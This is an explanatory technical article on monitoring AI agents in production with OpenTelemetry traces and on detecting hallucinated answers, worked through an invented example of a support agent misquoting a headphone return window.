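# Monitoring AI agents in production and detecting hallucinated answers

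## What is observability for an AI agent, and what counts as a hallucination?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to work through a task in several steps, and that can call tools such as a search engine or a database. Observability means being able to work out what a running system did, and why, from the data it emits. Companies whose agents deal with customers want observability partly to catch the usual software problems, such as slow responses, failed connections and unexpected bills, and partly to catch hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Hallucinations are as fluently written as the rest of the model's output.

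OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes agents as systems in which the model itself directs the process and the use of tools. (OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies standard ways of recording what software does.) The agent runs in a loop. The model reads the goal and writes out what to do next, such as a call to a tool. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again, until it produces an answer. No programmer scripts these steps in advance. Often one of the calls is a retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. The model can draw only on the results of its calls, the customer's message, its standing instructions, and whatever it absorbed in training.

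### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself, and OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes three forms of it. A log is a timestamped message, such as a note that an order lookup started at 14:03:07. Logs aren't necessarily tied to a particular request, so they are a poor way to reconstruct one. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as requests per second or the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. A trace is a record of everything that happened while the system handled one request. It consists of linked spans, each a timed step with a name and attached details. A root span covers the whole request, and the other spans are nested under it. The spans for a web page might cover a gateway, a backend service and a database, while those for an agent are mostly model calls and tool calls. OpenTelemetry publishes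 conventions for naming the data in agent spans.

Monitoring is an older and narrower practice than observability. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers who run the company's services, defines it as collecting and displaying real-time numbers about a system. For a team that can watch only four numbers, the guide recommends latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is). An engineer sets a threshold for each number and gets an alert when the number crosses it.

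All of this assumes that somebody foresaw the fault. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, where a team must choose its questions before a failure, from observability, where it can form them afterwards. "Is the order database refusing more than 1% of requests?" is a monitoring question. Nobody sets an alert for "Which customers heard the wrong return period last week, and what had the agent looked up before it answered them?", and a team can answer that question only if the traces are detailed enough. Honeycomb sells observability software and has an incentive to exaggerate the contrast, but the distinction is sound and matters more for agents than for most software.

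### A wrong answer about headphones

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that her headphones arrived 40 days ago and she would like to return them. The model first calls the order database, which returns the delivery date and shows that the account has no membership. It then searches the shop's help pages and retrieves the returns policy, which allows returns within 30 days of delivery, or 60 days for members. It replies, "You have 60 days from delivery, so you can still send them back." But she is not a member, so her return window closed ten days ago.

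The trace of this conversation has a root span and, beneath it, three model calls with two tool calls in between, all of which look normal on a dashboard. Latency is normal because the model takes no longer to write "60" than "30". The error rate does not change because the database found the order, the search found the right page, both returned a success status, and no code crashed. Cost is normal because model providers typically charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), and the false reply is about as long as the true one would have been.

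Engineers knew about this kind of gap before there were agents. Google counts a success code with the wrong content behind it as an error, and warns that only end-to-end system tests can detect it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but whose "Add to Cart" button does not always add the black shoes the customer clicked on. Agents are harder to test. A tester knows beforehand what should be in the cart, but the right answer to a question about a return depends on the customer, the order and the wording of the question. The model may also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. *What Is AI Observability?* (Imoh, 2026) lists this variability and silent failure among the reasons ordinary monitoring falls short. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) likewise notes that an agent can finish its task without interruption and still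 have gone wrong on the way.

A person who reads the membership line and then the reply will spot the mistake in seconds, but nobody reads thousands of conversations a day. Companies therefore use detectors, which are automatic methods that label or score an output as hallucinated. Before building a detector, they have to decide what it should flag.

### What the word covers

A hallucination is usually defined broadly, as model output stated as fact that is false or that the available evidence does not support. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition, covering content that is factually wrong, contradicts itself, or has no reliable basis.

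*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history behind the "or" in that definition. The word "hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models grew more capable, it came to mean plain factual error as well. The source-based sense is still in use, and a sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model's input states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

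Liu and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity by making the standard of truth explicit. An evaluator must specify a reference world W, which is whatever counts as true for the task; a view V, which is the part of W the model can access; and a conflict policy P, which sets how to resolve disagreements between sources. The evaluator then splits the model's output y for an input x into a set C(y) of separate factual claims. A truth function T(x, c), which depends on W and P, labels each claim c true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

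In the headphones example, W is the shop's order database and its returns policy, V is the order record and the policy page that the agent fetched, and P ranks both above anything the model learned in training. "You have 60 days" and "you can still send them back" are both false, and either one would be enough to make the answer a hallucination. If the agent had added that the warehouse handles returns within three days, that claim would be unknown, because W contains nothing about warehouse times. It would count as a hallucination only under the wide definition, not the formal one.

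The formalism makes the choices behind a hallucination rate explicit, which is useful when two vendors quote rates that count different things. Someone still has to decide how to split a paragraph into claims, and Liu and colleagues concede that open-ended questions come with no complete reference world.

### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded, or "faithful" in many papers, when the evidence in the model's input supports it. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of test cases for individual reasoning steps, a step passes when the context supports each of its claims or the claims follow logically from the context. Factuality is whether the answer is true of the world, regardless of the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and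 a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. A checker needs only the article to establish that the summary is ungrounded.

The two properties vary independently, so there are four combinations. All the cases below are variants of the invented return.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The agent reads the order record and the policy and replies that the 30-day window has closed. | The order record carries a wrong delivery date. The parcel really came 25 days ago, but the agent follows the record and refuses the return. |
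| Ungrounded | The policy search returns nothing. The agent replies "30 days" anyway, which happens to be the rule. | The agent tells a non-member that she has 60 days. |

People disagree about the lucky guess in the lower left cell. It does the customer no harm today, but the reply did not come from the shop's policy, so it may well stay the same when the policy changes. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which concerns questions about geography, argues that accuracy scores cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied material from one that ignored it and happened to be right. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) exposes such guesses by pairing each question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. A faithful model should decline to answer when the key information is missing, so a correct answer in that case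 suggests that the model drew on its training.

The refused return in the upper right cell is worse for the customer, and it is harder to catch because comparing the reply with the evidence reveals no mismatch.

### Errors that resemble hallucinations

A software error is a fault in the code around the model. If the order lookup times out and the customer gets an apology, conventional monitoring will report the timeout. A bug could also make the lookup return somebody else's order. The model may then summarise that order perfectly, but the lookup needs to be fixed.

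An outdated source is a similar case. If the shop has changed its policy but left the old page online, an agent that quotes the old page gives a false answer that its source fully supports. This answer is a hallucination under the wide definition, because it is false, but not when the retrieved page is the reference world. Either way, someone has to update the page, because changing the model would not help.

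*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a false answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. The headphone trace doesn't show whether the model knew the correct answer, and hallucination doesn't require that it did. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student guessing on a hard exam. It produces a plausible answer because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Liu and colleagues would exclude some of these cases from the definition. They reserve "hallucination" for errors caused by a wrong picture of the world, and treat a confident tone that training has instilled despite uncertainty as an incentive problem. The distinction is clear in theory, but a company looking at a false reply usually cannot tell which of the two produced it.

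The wording of a reply also gives little indication of whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main subject removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have reduced hedging somewhat, but companies give their support agents similar instructions.

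### Hallucinations inside the run

An agent can go wrong well before its final answer. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop in which each step uses the result of the previous one. The agent forms a plan p from a goal g and its current belief b about the situation, then turns the plan into an action a, usually a tool call. The environment returns an observation o, which updates b for the next round. The agent has no direct access to the true state of affairs, such as what the shop's customers have bought and when it arrived, so it has to rely on b. An error at any step feeds into the steps after it.

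*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent hallucination, which roughly correspond to p, a and o.

In a planning hallucination, the agent invents a premise and acts on it. In one of their examples, an agent searching for a film with a particular Australian actor decides to go through Australian productions first because it assumes, without evidence, that local actors often star in local genre films. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it assumed that anyone with a long order history is a member and searched only for the members' terms.

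A tool-use hallucination occurs in the tool call itself. The agent names a tool that does not exist, makes up a parameter, puts a value in the wrong field or passes an input that does not fit the task. For example, it might look up an order number that the customer never gave.

In a perception hallucination, the plan and the call are fine, but the agent misreads, omits or distorts the result. In one test run, a database returned the author Yessenia Barrows with the number 5, and the agent reported 8. The headphone case seems to fit here too, because the agent made the right two calls and then left out the membership line.

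An agent's misreading can do more damage than a wrong number. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an agent has to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and Mike's conversation stays on the screen. The agent continues as if the page had changed and sends Mark's password to Mike. The paper also stresses that hallucinated actions are only a subset of wrong ones. For example, an agent that picks a button at random in unfamiliar software has made a mistake but has not misrepresented anything in its input.

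How often plain misreading still happens depends on the model and on what it has to read. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests a dozen models in artificial environments where the truth is known exactly. The strongest models make almost no mistakes about what is directly in view, but they still fail when they have to remember earlier observations or work out what a chain of events will lead to. These results suggest that an agent is least likely to get the membership line wrong when it has just arrived, and more likely to after a long conversation about something else.

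The three labels are harder to apply to naturally occurring errors than to planted ones. Qiu and colleagues knew each error's kind in advance because they planted it, altering one turn of a genuine run and then adjusting the later turns to match. In a natural run, the shop's agent may have skipped the membership line or assumed membership from the start, and the reply would be the same. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 693 runs using five categories: planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and human interaction. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination 98.9% of the time, and on the category 81.9% of the time. The benchmark also counts a run as hallucinated whenever its plausible-looking final answer differs from the known correct one, which includes arithmetic errors that a stricter definition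 would exclude.

### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss hallucinations or flag sound answers. Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. It equals TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of hallucinated answers flagged and FN is the number missed. Specificity is the share of sound answers that the detector leaves unflagged. It equals TN / (TN + FP), where TN is the number of sound answers left unflagged and FP is the number flagged by mistake. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

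A crude detector could flag any answer containing a hedge. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, so the detector's sensitivity would be 24.7% and it would miss about three in four errors. The models also hedged 11.1% of their correct answers, so its specificity would be 88.9% and it would raise few false alarms.

Most detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the team chooses the score above which to flag an answer. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more sound answers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Sadi and colleagues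 sorted the wording of each answer into three levels (hedged, qualified, assertive) and measured how well the levels separated wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

Better detectors look at something other than tone, and their options depend on whether there is evidence to check the answer against. Qiu and colleagues divide them into reference-based and reference-free. A reference-based check compares the output with documents, records or search results. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's output, can do this for the headphones if its input includes the order record and the policy page, which together show that 60 days is wrong. A reference-free check has to rely on the model that produced the answer. It might ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or it might use a probe,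 a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If the customer had asked whether the headphones would survive a run in the rain, and the agent had replied without looking anything up, the trace would contain no document to compare the reply with. Only a reference-free check would then be possible, unless the detector searched for evidence itself.

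## What does the record of an agent's run contain, and what does it leave out?

OpenTelemetry's naming rules for agent telemetry go by the name "generative AI semantic conventions". A semantic convention fixes the name and meaning of a piece of telemetry, so that one vendor's viewer can read spans from another vendor's library. Under these conventions the trace of the headphone conversation might look like this, with made-up names for the agent, the model and the tools:

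```
invoke_agent returns-agent
├── chat shop-model                 asks for the order
├── execute_tool get_order
│   └── tools/call get_order        the database server's side of the call
├── chat shop-model                 asks for the returns policy
├── execute_tool search_help_pages
│   └── retrieval help-pages
└── chat shop-model                 writes the reply
```

The `invoke_agent` span runs from the customer's message to the reply. Each `chat` span is one call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is one run of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also defines a `retrieval` span for a search of a document store. Here, that search happens inside the help-page tool.

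A trace records the model's request for a tool and the running of that tool in separate spans. The first `chat` span ends with a request to look up the order, and the `execute_tool get_order` span begins when the software acts on that request. If the model asked for a tool that does not exist, the trace would typically show a `chat` span ending in a tool request, followed by a failed tool span or no tool span. Few other hallucinations can be detected from the arrangement of the spans.

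How much of the tree a company sees depends on where the agent runs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run inside the company's own program from remote agent services such as AWS Bedrock Agents. With a remote service, the shop's code sends one call and gets one answer, and the tree includes the steps in between only if the service exports them.

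A trace covers a single request, so a customer who sends four messages will usually leave four traces. A shared conversation ID links them, and Honeycomb's viewer can group only spans that carry one into a conversation. The link helps with detecting hallucinations because the evidence against an answer may be in an earlier trace, for instance if the customer mentioned two messages earlier that her membership had lapsed.

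### Calls that cross into another system

The order lookup in the tree goes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The agent's program is the MCP client, and the program in front of the order database is the MCP server. Each produces its own telemetry, so their traces are separate unless someone links them. AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, based on a talk by Alex Volkov and Benjamin Eckel, describes developers who add MCP tools to an agent and, when something goes wrong, cannot tell whether the fault is in the agent, the call or the remote server.

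The client can fix this by sending the trace's identity with the call. An MCP message can include a `_meta` field for extra information, where the client puts a `traceparent` value containing the IDs of the trace and the span that made the call. The server then opens its own span with the same trace ID and names the client's span as the parent. The Model Context Protocol documentation specifies the key's exact name because a library that used a longer variant would break the link.

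Support for this is recent. According to *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, a page in the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, version 2 of the official Python package for MCP passes the trace identity on automatically. For version 1, Strands has to patch private parts of the package to pick up the identity on the server's side. The client's and server's halves of the trace must also end up in the same place. If a delivery company ran the server, its spans would normally go to its own systems, and the shop would have only the client's half.

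### What each span contains

The conventions divide a span's attributes (its attached details) into those a library should normally fill in and those it should add only if someone has opted in.

| Span | Present by default, where available | Present only after opting in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent's name and version, conversation ID, model, token counts | Customer's messages, replies, standing instructions |
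| `chat` | Provider, model requested, model that answered, settings, token counts, finish reason | Full input and output, standing instructions, list of available tools |
| `execute_tool` | Tool's name and description, ID of the call | Arguments passed to the tool, result it returned |
| `retrieval` | Data source, number of documents requested | Search query, documents found |

If a step failed, its span also has an error type.

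A trace records the requested model and the model that answered as separate attributes because they can differ. In an example from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the request is for `gpt-4o` and the response comes from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, a dated version of that model. If the shop's agent began misquoting the return period on Tuesday and the answering model had changed on Monday, the team could find the change in the trace and investigate it as a possible cause.

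The finish reason records why the model stopped writing. In the headphone trace, the first two `chat` spans end with `tool_calls`. The third ends with `stop`, which means the model finished its reply. A value of `length` means the model hit a limit, so the reply may break off mid-sentence.

Token counts are easy to get wrong. Providers cache recently processed input and charge less for reusing it. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, points out that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its main input count while Anthropic reports them separately. The conventions call for the total, so a library that copies each provider's figure unchanged will make a heavily cached Anthropic call look almost free beside an identical OpenAI call. Holloran also warns that if the span covers only the last attempt, a rejected call followed by a successful retry looks like a single fast call.

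These attributes give only crude hints about hallucination. If the policy search had returned nothing, the input to the last model call would have been shorter than usual, and an alert on input length might have caught the failed search. In the headphone case, the input included both the policy and the order record, and the model still got the answer wrong.

### The default leaves out the words

By default, the last `chat` span in the headphone trace might contain a model name, 1,850 input tokens, 17 output tokens, a duration of 1.2 seconds and the finish reason `stop`. If the agent had correctly refused the return, the span would have differed by a few output tokens. Neither version would include any text about headphones, membership or 60 days. A default trace therefore cannot show that a reply contains a false statement, even when every step is present and correctly labelled.

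OpenTelemetry tells library writers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because such content is often sensitive and large. It also mentions storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to operational data and customer data separately. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* confirms that tool arguments are also left out by default, so the record contains only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations.

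Leaving content capture off by default makes sense, since customers type addresses and card numbers into support chats and an engineer investigating slow replies doesn't need to read them. But a company can then collect months of complete-looking traces without any evidence of whether the answers were true. If it turns content capture on after the first complaint, it can't recover the earlier conversations.

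Greptime and Holloran give different names for the setting that turns on content recording. Greptime sets `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` to `true`. Holloran, writing seven months later, uses `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, which can record content on spans, in separate events, or both. Software usually ignores settings it does not recognise, so a team that copies the wrong name may get traces without content and no error message. The safest test is to open a real trace and look for the customer's question.

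Opting in does not guarantee that the record contains all the evidence, either. The `retrieval` span only has to hold an ID and a relevance score for each document found. In the headphone case, that would identify the returns policy but not record its text, and if the shop edited the page the next day, the ID would lead to the new version. The wording the model received would be found only in the tool's result or in the input to the next model call.

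### Three ways to handle the content

OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for prompts, answers and instructions, and recommends a different one for each situation.

| | Record nothing | Record on the span | Store elsewhere, with a reference on the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Customers' words stay out of the telemetry | Anyone with access to the traces can read them | The content store can have its own permissions and deletion dates |
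| Size | Small | Long inputs may exceed what the tracing system accepts | Spans stay small, and the bulk goes to cheaper storage |
| Access for a detector | None | Immediate | The detector must follow the reference and have permission to read the content |
| Recommended for | The default | Testing, or live systems with manageable volume and compliant storage | Live systems with high volume or sensitive data |

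Size is a bigger problem for agents than for single questions, because each model call normally includes everything that came before it. With full capture on spans, the headphone trace would contain the order record three times, first as the tool's result and then in the inputs to the second and third model calls. If every step adds the same amount of text m, n model calls together receive m(1 + 2 + … + n) = m·n(n + 1)/2. That is 6m for three calls and 465m for thirty, although the thirty-call run produced only 30m of distinct text.

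One response is to shorten long messages, which the conventions allow. This is risky for hallucination checks because the decisive evidence may be a single line near the end of a long record. Redaction can also remove needed evidence. The conventions let a team install a function that can alter messages before the library records them, for example to remove names. If that function also removed membership status as personal data, no detector could tell from the stored content that the headphone reply was wrong.

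Greptime reports that most teams in production end up storing content elsewhere, though it gives no figures and sells a database that can serve as the store. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions still lists a common format for the reference to that content as future work, so one vendor's detector may not be able to follow a reference that another vendor's library wrote. A fourth option is to put inputs and outputs in an event, a separate timestamped record linked to the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines one, but not every programming language supports such events yet.

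Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The organisations using these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

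### What a later check can read

A hallucination detector can use content recorded in a trace only if it receives the part of the trace that contains it. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* describes this limit on its own platform, which stores traces and runs LLM judges on them. An evaluator aimed at one observation, Langfuse's term for a step such as a span, receives only the data on that observation, not data from the steps beside or beneath it.

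A judge could therefore reach different verdicts on the same false reply, depending on where the team had aimed it:

- On the last `chat` span, with full capture, the judge receives the order record, the policy and the reply. It has everything it needs to find the mistake.
- On the root span, it may receive only the customer's question and the reply. "You have 60 days from delivery" then looks like a plausible answer to somebody whose headphones arrived 40 days ago.
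- On the policy search, it receives the 30-day and 60-day rules but no reply to compare them with.

A judge that evaluates the root span gets the exchange as the customer saw it, but Langfuse warns that it misses the steps beneath unless the application copies the necessary context onto the root span. Developers have to write that code before the conversation takes place.

Other platforms set different limits on how much of the record an evaluator reads. OpenObserve lets a team score a span, a whole trace or a session. Langfuse also had evaluators that read whole traces, but it scheduled them to stop producing results on its cloud service on 16 November 2026. For new set-ups it recommends evaluators that read a single observation, which it says finish in seconds instead of minutes. These evaluators leave more work to whoever writes the instrumentation.

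What the record contains also depends on where a company collects its telemetry. Some companies route all their model calls through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the model providers. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, concedes that a gateway alone does not produce a complete agent trace. It records the models, tokens and delays of the calls that pass through it, but not a document search or local tool that bypasses it. A gateway at the shop would miss the help-page search and receive the policy only when the agent passed it to the model.

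The conventions define an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for recording an evaluator's verdict. It has fields for the name of the quality assessed, a numerical score, a label and a free-text explanation. For the headphones, these might be "groundedness", 0, "fail" and "the order record shows no membership". The label clarifies the score, since 1 can be good on one system and bad on another. The event is attached to the span that the evaluator assessed or, if that span's ID is unavailable, includes the ID of the model's response, so an engineer can go from a bad score to the step that was assessed. OpenTelemetry supplies only the format, and the explanation needs the same care as the messages because it may repeat what the customer wrote.

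### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime, the group first aimed to agree on a few attributes for single model calls, such as the model's name, the tokens used and the time taken. Before version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, libraries recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 gathered the messages into three attributes for instructions, inputs and outputs. Version 1.38 added the evaluation event, 1.39 the rules for MCP, 1.40 the retrieval span and 1.41 a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning.

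In June 2026 the project moved these conventions into a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice, replaced the old text. Wang found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. On 4 December 2026 Holloran reported that everything in it still had the status "Development", so attribute names can change.

Attribute names do change. The attribute for a model's provider used to be `gen_ai.system` and is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. The number of tokens written to a cache appears under `cache_creation` in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of attributes from before the move, and under `cache_write` in Holloran's post. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry asks libraries that emit version 1.36 or earlier to keep doing so until the user opts in to the newer names. Two services in one company can therefore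 follow this advice and still label the same fact differently. Greptime considers the core concepts settled and thinks building on them is a reasonable bet. Holloran also uses the conventions but advises teams to pin the version of their instrumentation and avoid dashboards that they cannot rename.

Competing naming schemes add to the confusion. OpenInference, used by Arize's Phoenix platform, is older than the official OpenTelemetry conventions and records the model's name under `llm.model_name` instead of `gen_ai.request.model`. TruLens' *MCP Instrumentation* describes another set of names, which begin with `ai.observability.mcp`. A design proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server platform, suggests translating other schemes into the official names as telemetry passes through OpenTelemetry's collector, but this would not supply attributes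 that the original library never recorded.

The tools themselves fall into a few groups by function, though many products do more than one job:

- **Producing spans.** OpenTelemetry's own libraries, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry add telemetry to an application. For Python programs that call OpenAI's models this takes one line of code. Coding assistants including VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code have telemetry export built in.
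- **Recording traffic on the way to the model.** TrueFoundry's gateway is one example.
- **Storing and displaying traces.** Jaeger, Grafana Tempo and the Aspire Dashboard are open source, while Datadog and Honeycomb are commercial services.
- **Scoring answers as well as storing traces.** Langfuse is open source, and companies can run it on their own servers. Phoenix, TruLens, OpenObserve and Weave, from the company Weights & Biases, also work in this area. OpenObserve reserves the scoring of live traffic for its enterprise edition.

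The record of an agent's run leaves out any step that nobody has instrumented. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that instrumenting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work by inspecting a framework, writing the instrumentation and checking the resulting telemetry against the semantic conventions. Engineers review the plan and the code.

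### A design that records more

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a logging system that puts the model's written reasoning in the same record as its actions. They describe logging as a mapping L(S:E:C) → R. S is the "surface" on which something happened, E is the event, C is the surrounding metadata and R is the structured record that results. There are three surfaces:

- The operational surface covers the agent program's own functions. AgentTrace wraps each public function in code that logs the start of a call, a summary of its arguments, and then either a summary of the result or the error.
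- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies and any written plan or reasoning.
- The contextual surface covers contact with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

Records from all three share the same trace IDs, so a reader can follow a written plan to the database query that came after it. The reply about the headphones doesn't show whether the agent assumed the customer was a member or misread the query result. The reasoning might, if it contains a line such as "long-standing customer, so the 60-day rule applies" (an assumption) or "the record shows a member" (a misreading).

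AgentTrace can log reasoning only when the model returns it in a marked section, separate from the answer. Otherwise, it passes the output through without recording any reasoning. The operational log stores summaries of results, and a summary could omit the membership line as easily as the agent did. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the system as lightweight but report no experiments, so they have not measured its overhead in a live system or its usefulness in finding errors. Most of its contextual surface comes from OpenTelemetry's existing libraries, and its distinctive part is the reasoning. The official conventions provide a token count for reasoning, but the attributes listed before the move include none dedicated to the reasoning itself.

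### What no trace holds

The model generates its written reasoning token by token, just as it generates the reply, and that reasoning can leave out whatever decided the answer or give a reason that played no part. A note reading "the record shows a member" is evidence of a misreading, but the model could also have been justifying a number it was going to write anyway. Wang makes the narrower point that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. The computation happens in the model's internal activations, which the conventions do not record and which a company calling a hosted model normally never receives.

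The trace also doesn't establish whether the information the agent received was true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* distinguishes the view V, which is what the agent had in front of it, from the reference world W. A trace with full content preserves V but not W. If the order record gives the wrong delivery date, the trace copies that date, and someone has to consult the carrier or listen to the customer to discover the error. But if the shop later corrects its database, only the trace will show that the agent refused the return because of the date it received.

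## How is an answer checked against the evidence the agent was given?

A groundedness check compares the agent's answer with the evidence recorded in the trace, and it takes that evidence as correct.

### From a reply to a verdict

Software checks an answer in four steps: it collects the evidence, splits the answer into separate claims, tests each claim against the evidence, and combines the results into one verdict. Many detectors merge some of these steps, but *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate, which makes it convenient for working through the headphones example.

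The evidence here is the order record and the returns policy. The check also needs the date of the conversation, because the two documents alone don't show that 40 days have passed.

A language model then splits the reply into separate claims. For example, "You have 60 days from delivery, so you can still send them back" claims that the customer has 60 days from delivery and that she can still return the headphones. Each claim has to make sense on its own and keep its qualifiers, since dropping "usually" or "for members" changes what needs checking. Yu and colleagues give the splitting model only the answer, so that the evidence cannot influence how it words the claims. The drawback in a conversation is that "them" is unclear without the customer's question, which their system supplies at the next step.

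There an LLM judge gives each claim one of three labels. A claim is supported if the evidence entails it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and not mentioned if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. This is called entailment checking. The correct labels for the headphones depend on how much of the evidence is in the judge's input:

| Claim | Order record alone | Policy alone | Both |
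|---|---|---|---|
| She has 60 days from delivery | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Contradicted |
| She can still return the headphones | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Contradicted |

The order record contains no return period, and the policy doesn't show who is a member, so a detector that tests long evidence in pieces may miss what the two establish together. Yu and colleagues divide the evidence into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and label every claim against every window. A claim is contradicted if any window contradicts it, and supported if no window contradicts it and at least one supports it. The judge then rereads each claim against the whole evidence and can overrule the first result. On a set of 408 answers, the rereading raised sensitivity from 65.5% to 71.8% and left precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, almost unchanged at about 85%. On a larger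 set of 2,675 answers, it caught more hallucinations but added enough false alarms to cancel the gain.

Finally, a fixed rule flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or not mentioned. Some tools report a fraction instead. According to *GSAR* (2026), the faithfulness metric in the evaluation toolkit RAGAS is the share of claims that the evidence supports. If the shop's agent had made eight accurate claims about packaging and postage alongside its two false ones, it would score 0.8, but the customer would still post back headphones that the shop won't accept. *GSAR* criticizes such scores for giving a claim backed by a tool's result the same weight as one backed by general knowledge of the field.

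However, the strict rule multiplies false alarms. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a claim checker on 6,921 claims from human-annotated answers. It flagged 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but also 1,549 of the 5,715 sound ones, or 27%. If those false alarms were independent, a sound answer with nine claims would pass unflagged about 6% of the time (0.73⁹). The false alarms clustered, and about 16% of the sound answers passed. Another detector had already flagged all of these answers, so they were probably harder than average, but a checker with a tolerable false-alarm rate on individual claims can still flag too many sound answers to be usable.

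How the answer is split also affects the result. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that claim-level scores aren't comparable between systems that draw claim boundaries differently. Yu and colleagues compared splitting each sentence separately with splitting the answer as a whole. On question answering, the sentence-by-sentence method had higher sensitivity (89.2% against 83.0%) and slightly lower precision (73.5% against 75.5%).

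### Matching figures, identifiers and links

The test that takes the least compute uses no language model. Langfuse publishes a short function that extracts the numbers from the answer and the evidence, and flags the answer if it contains a number that the evidence does not. The same comparison works for order numbers, tracking codes and web links, which an agent should copy exactly. *AgentLTL* (2026) states a more general rule, that every entity in the final answer, such as an order number, must appear in the output of an earlier tool call.

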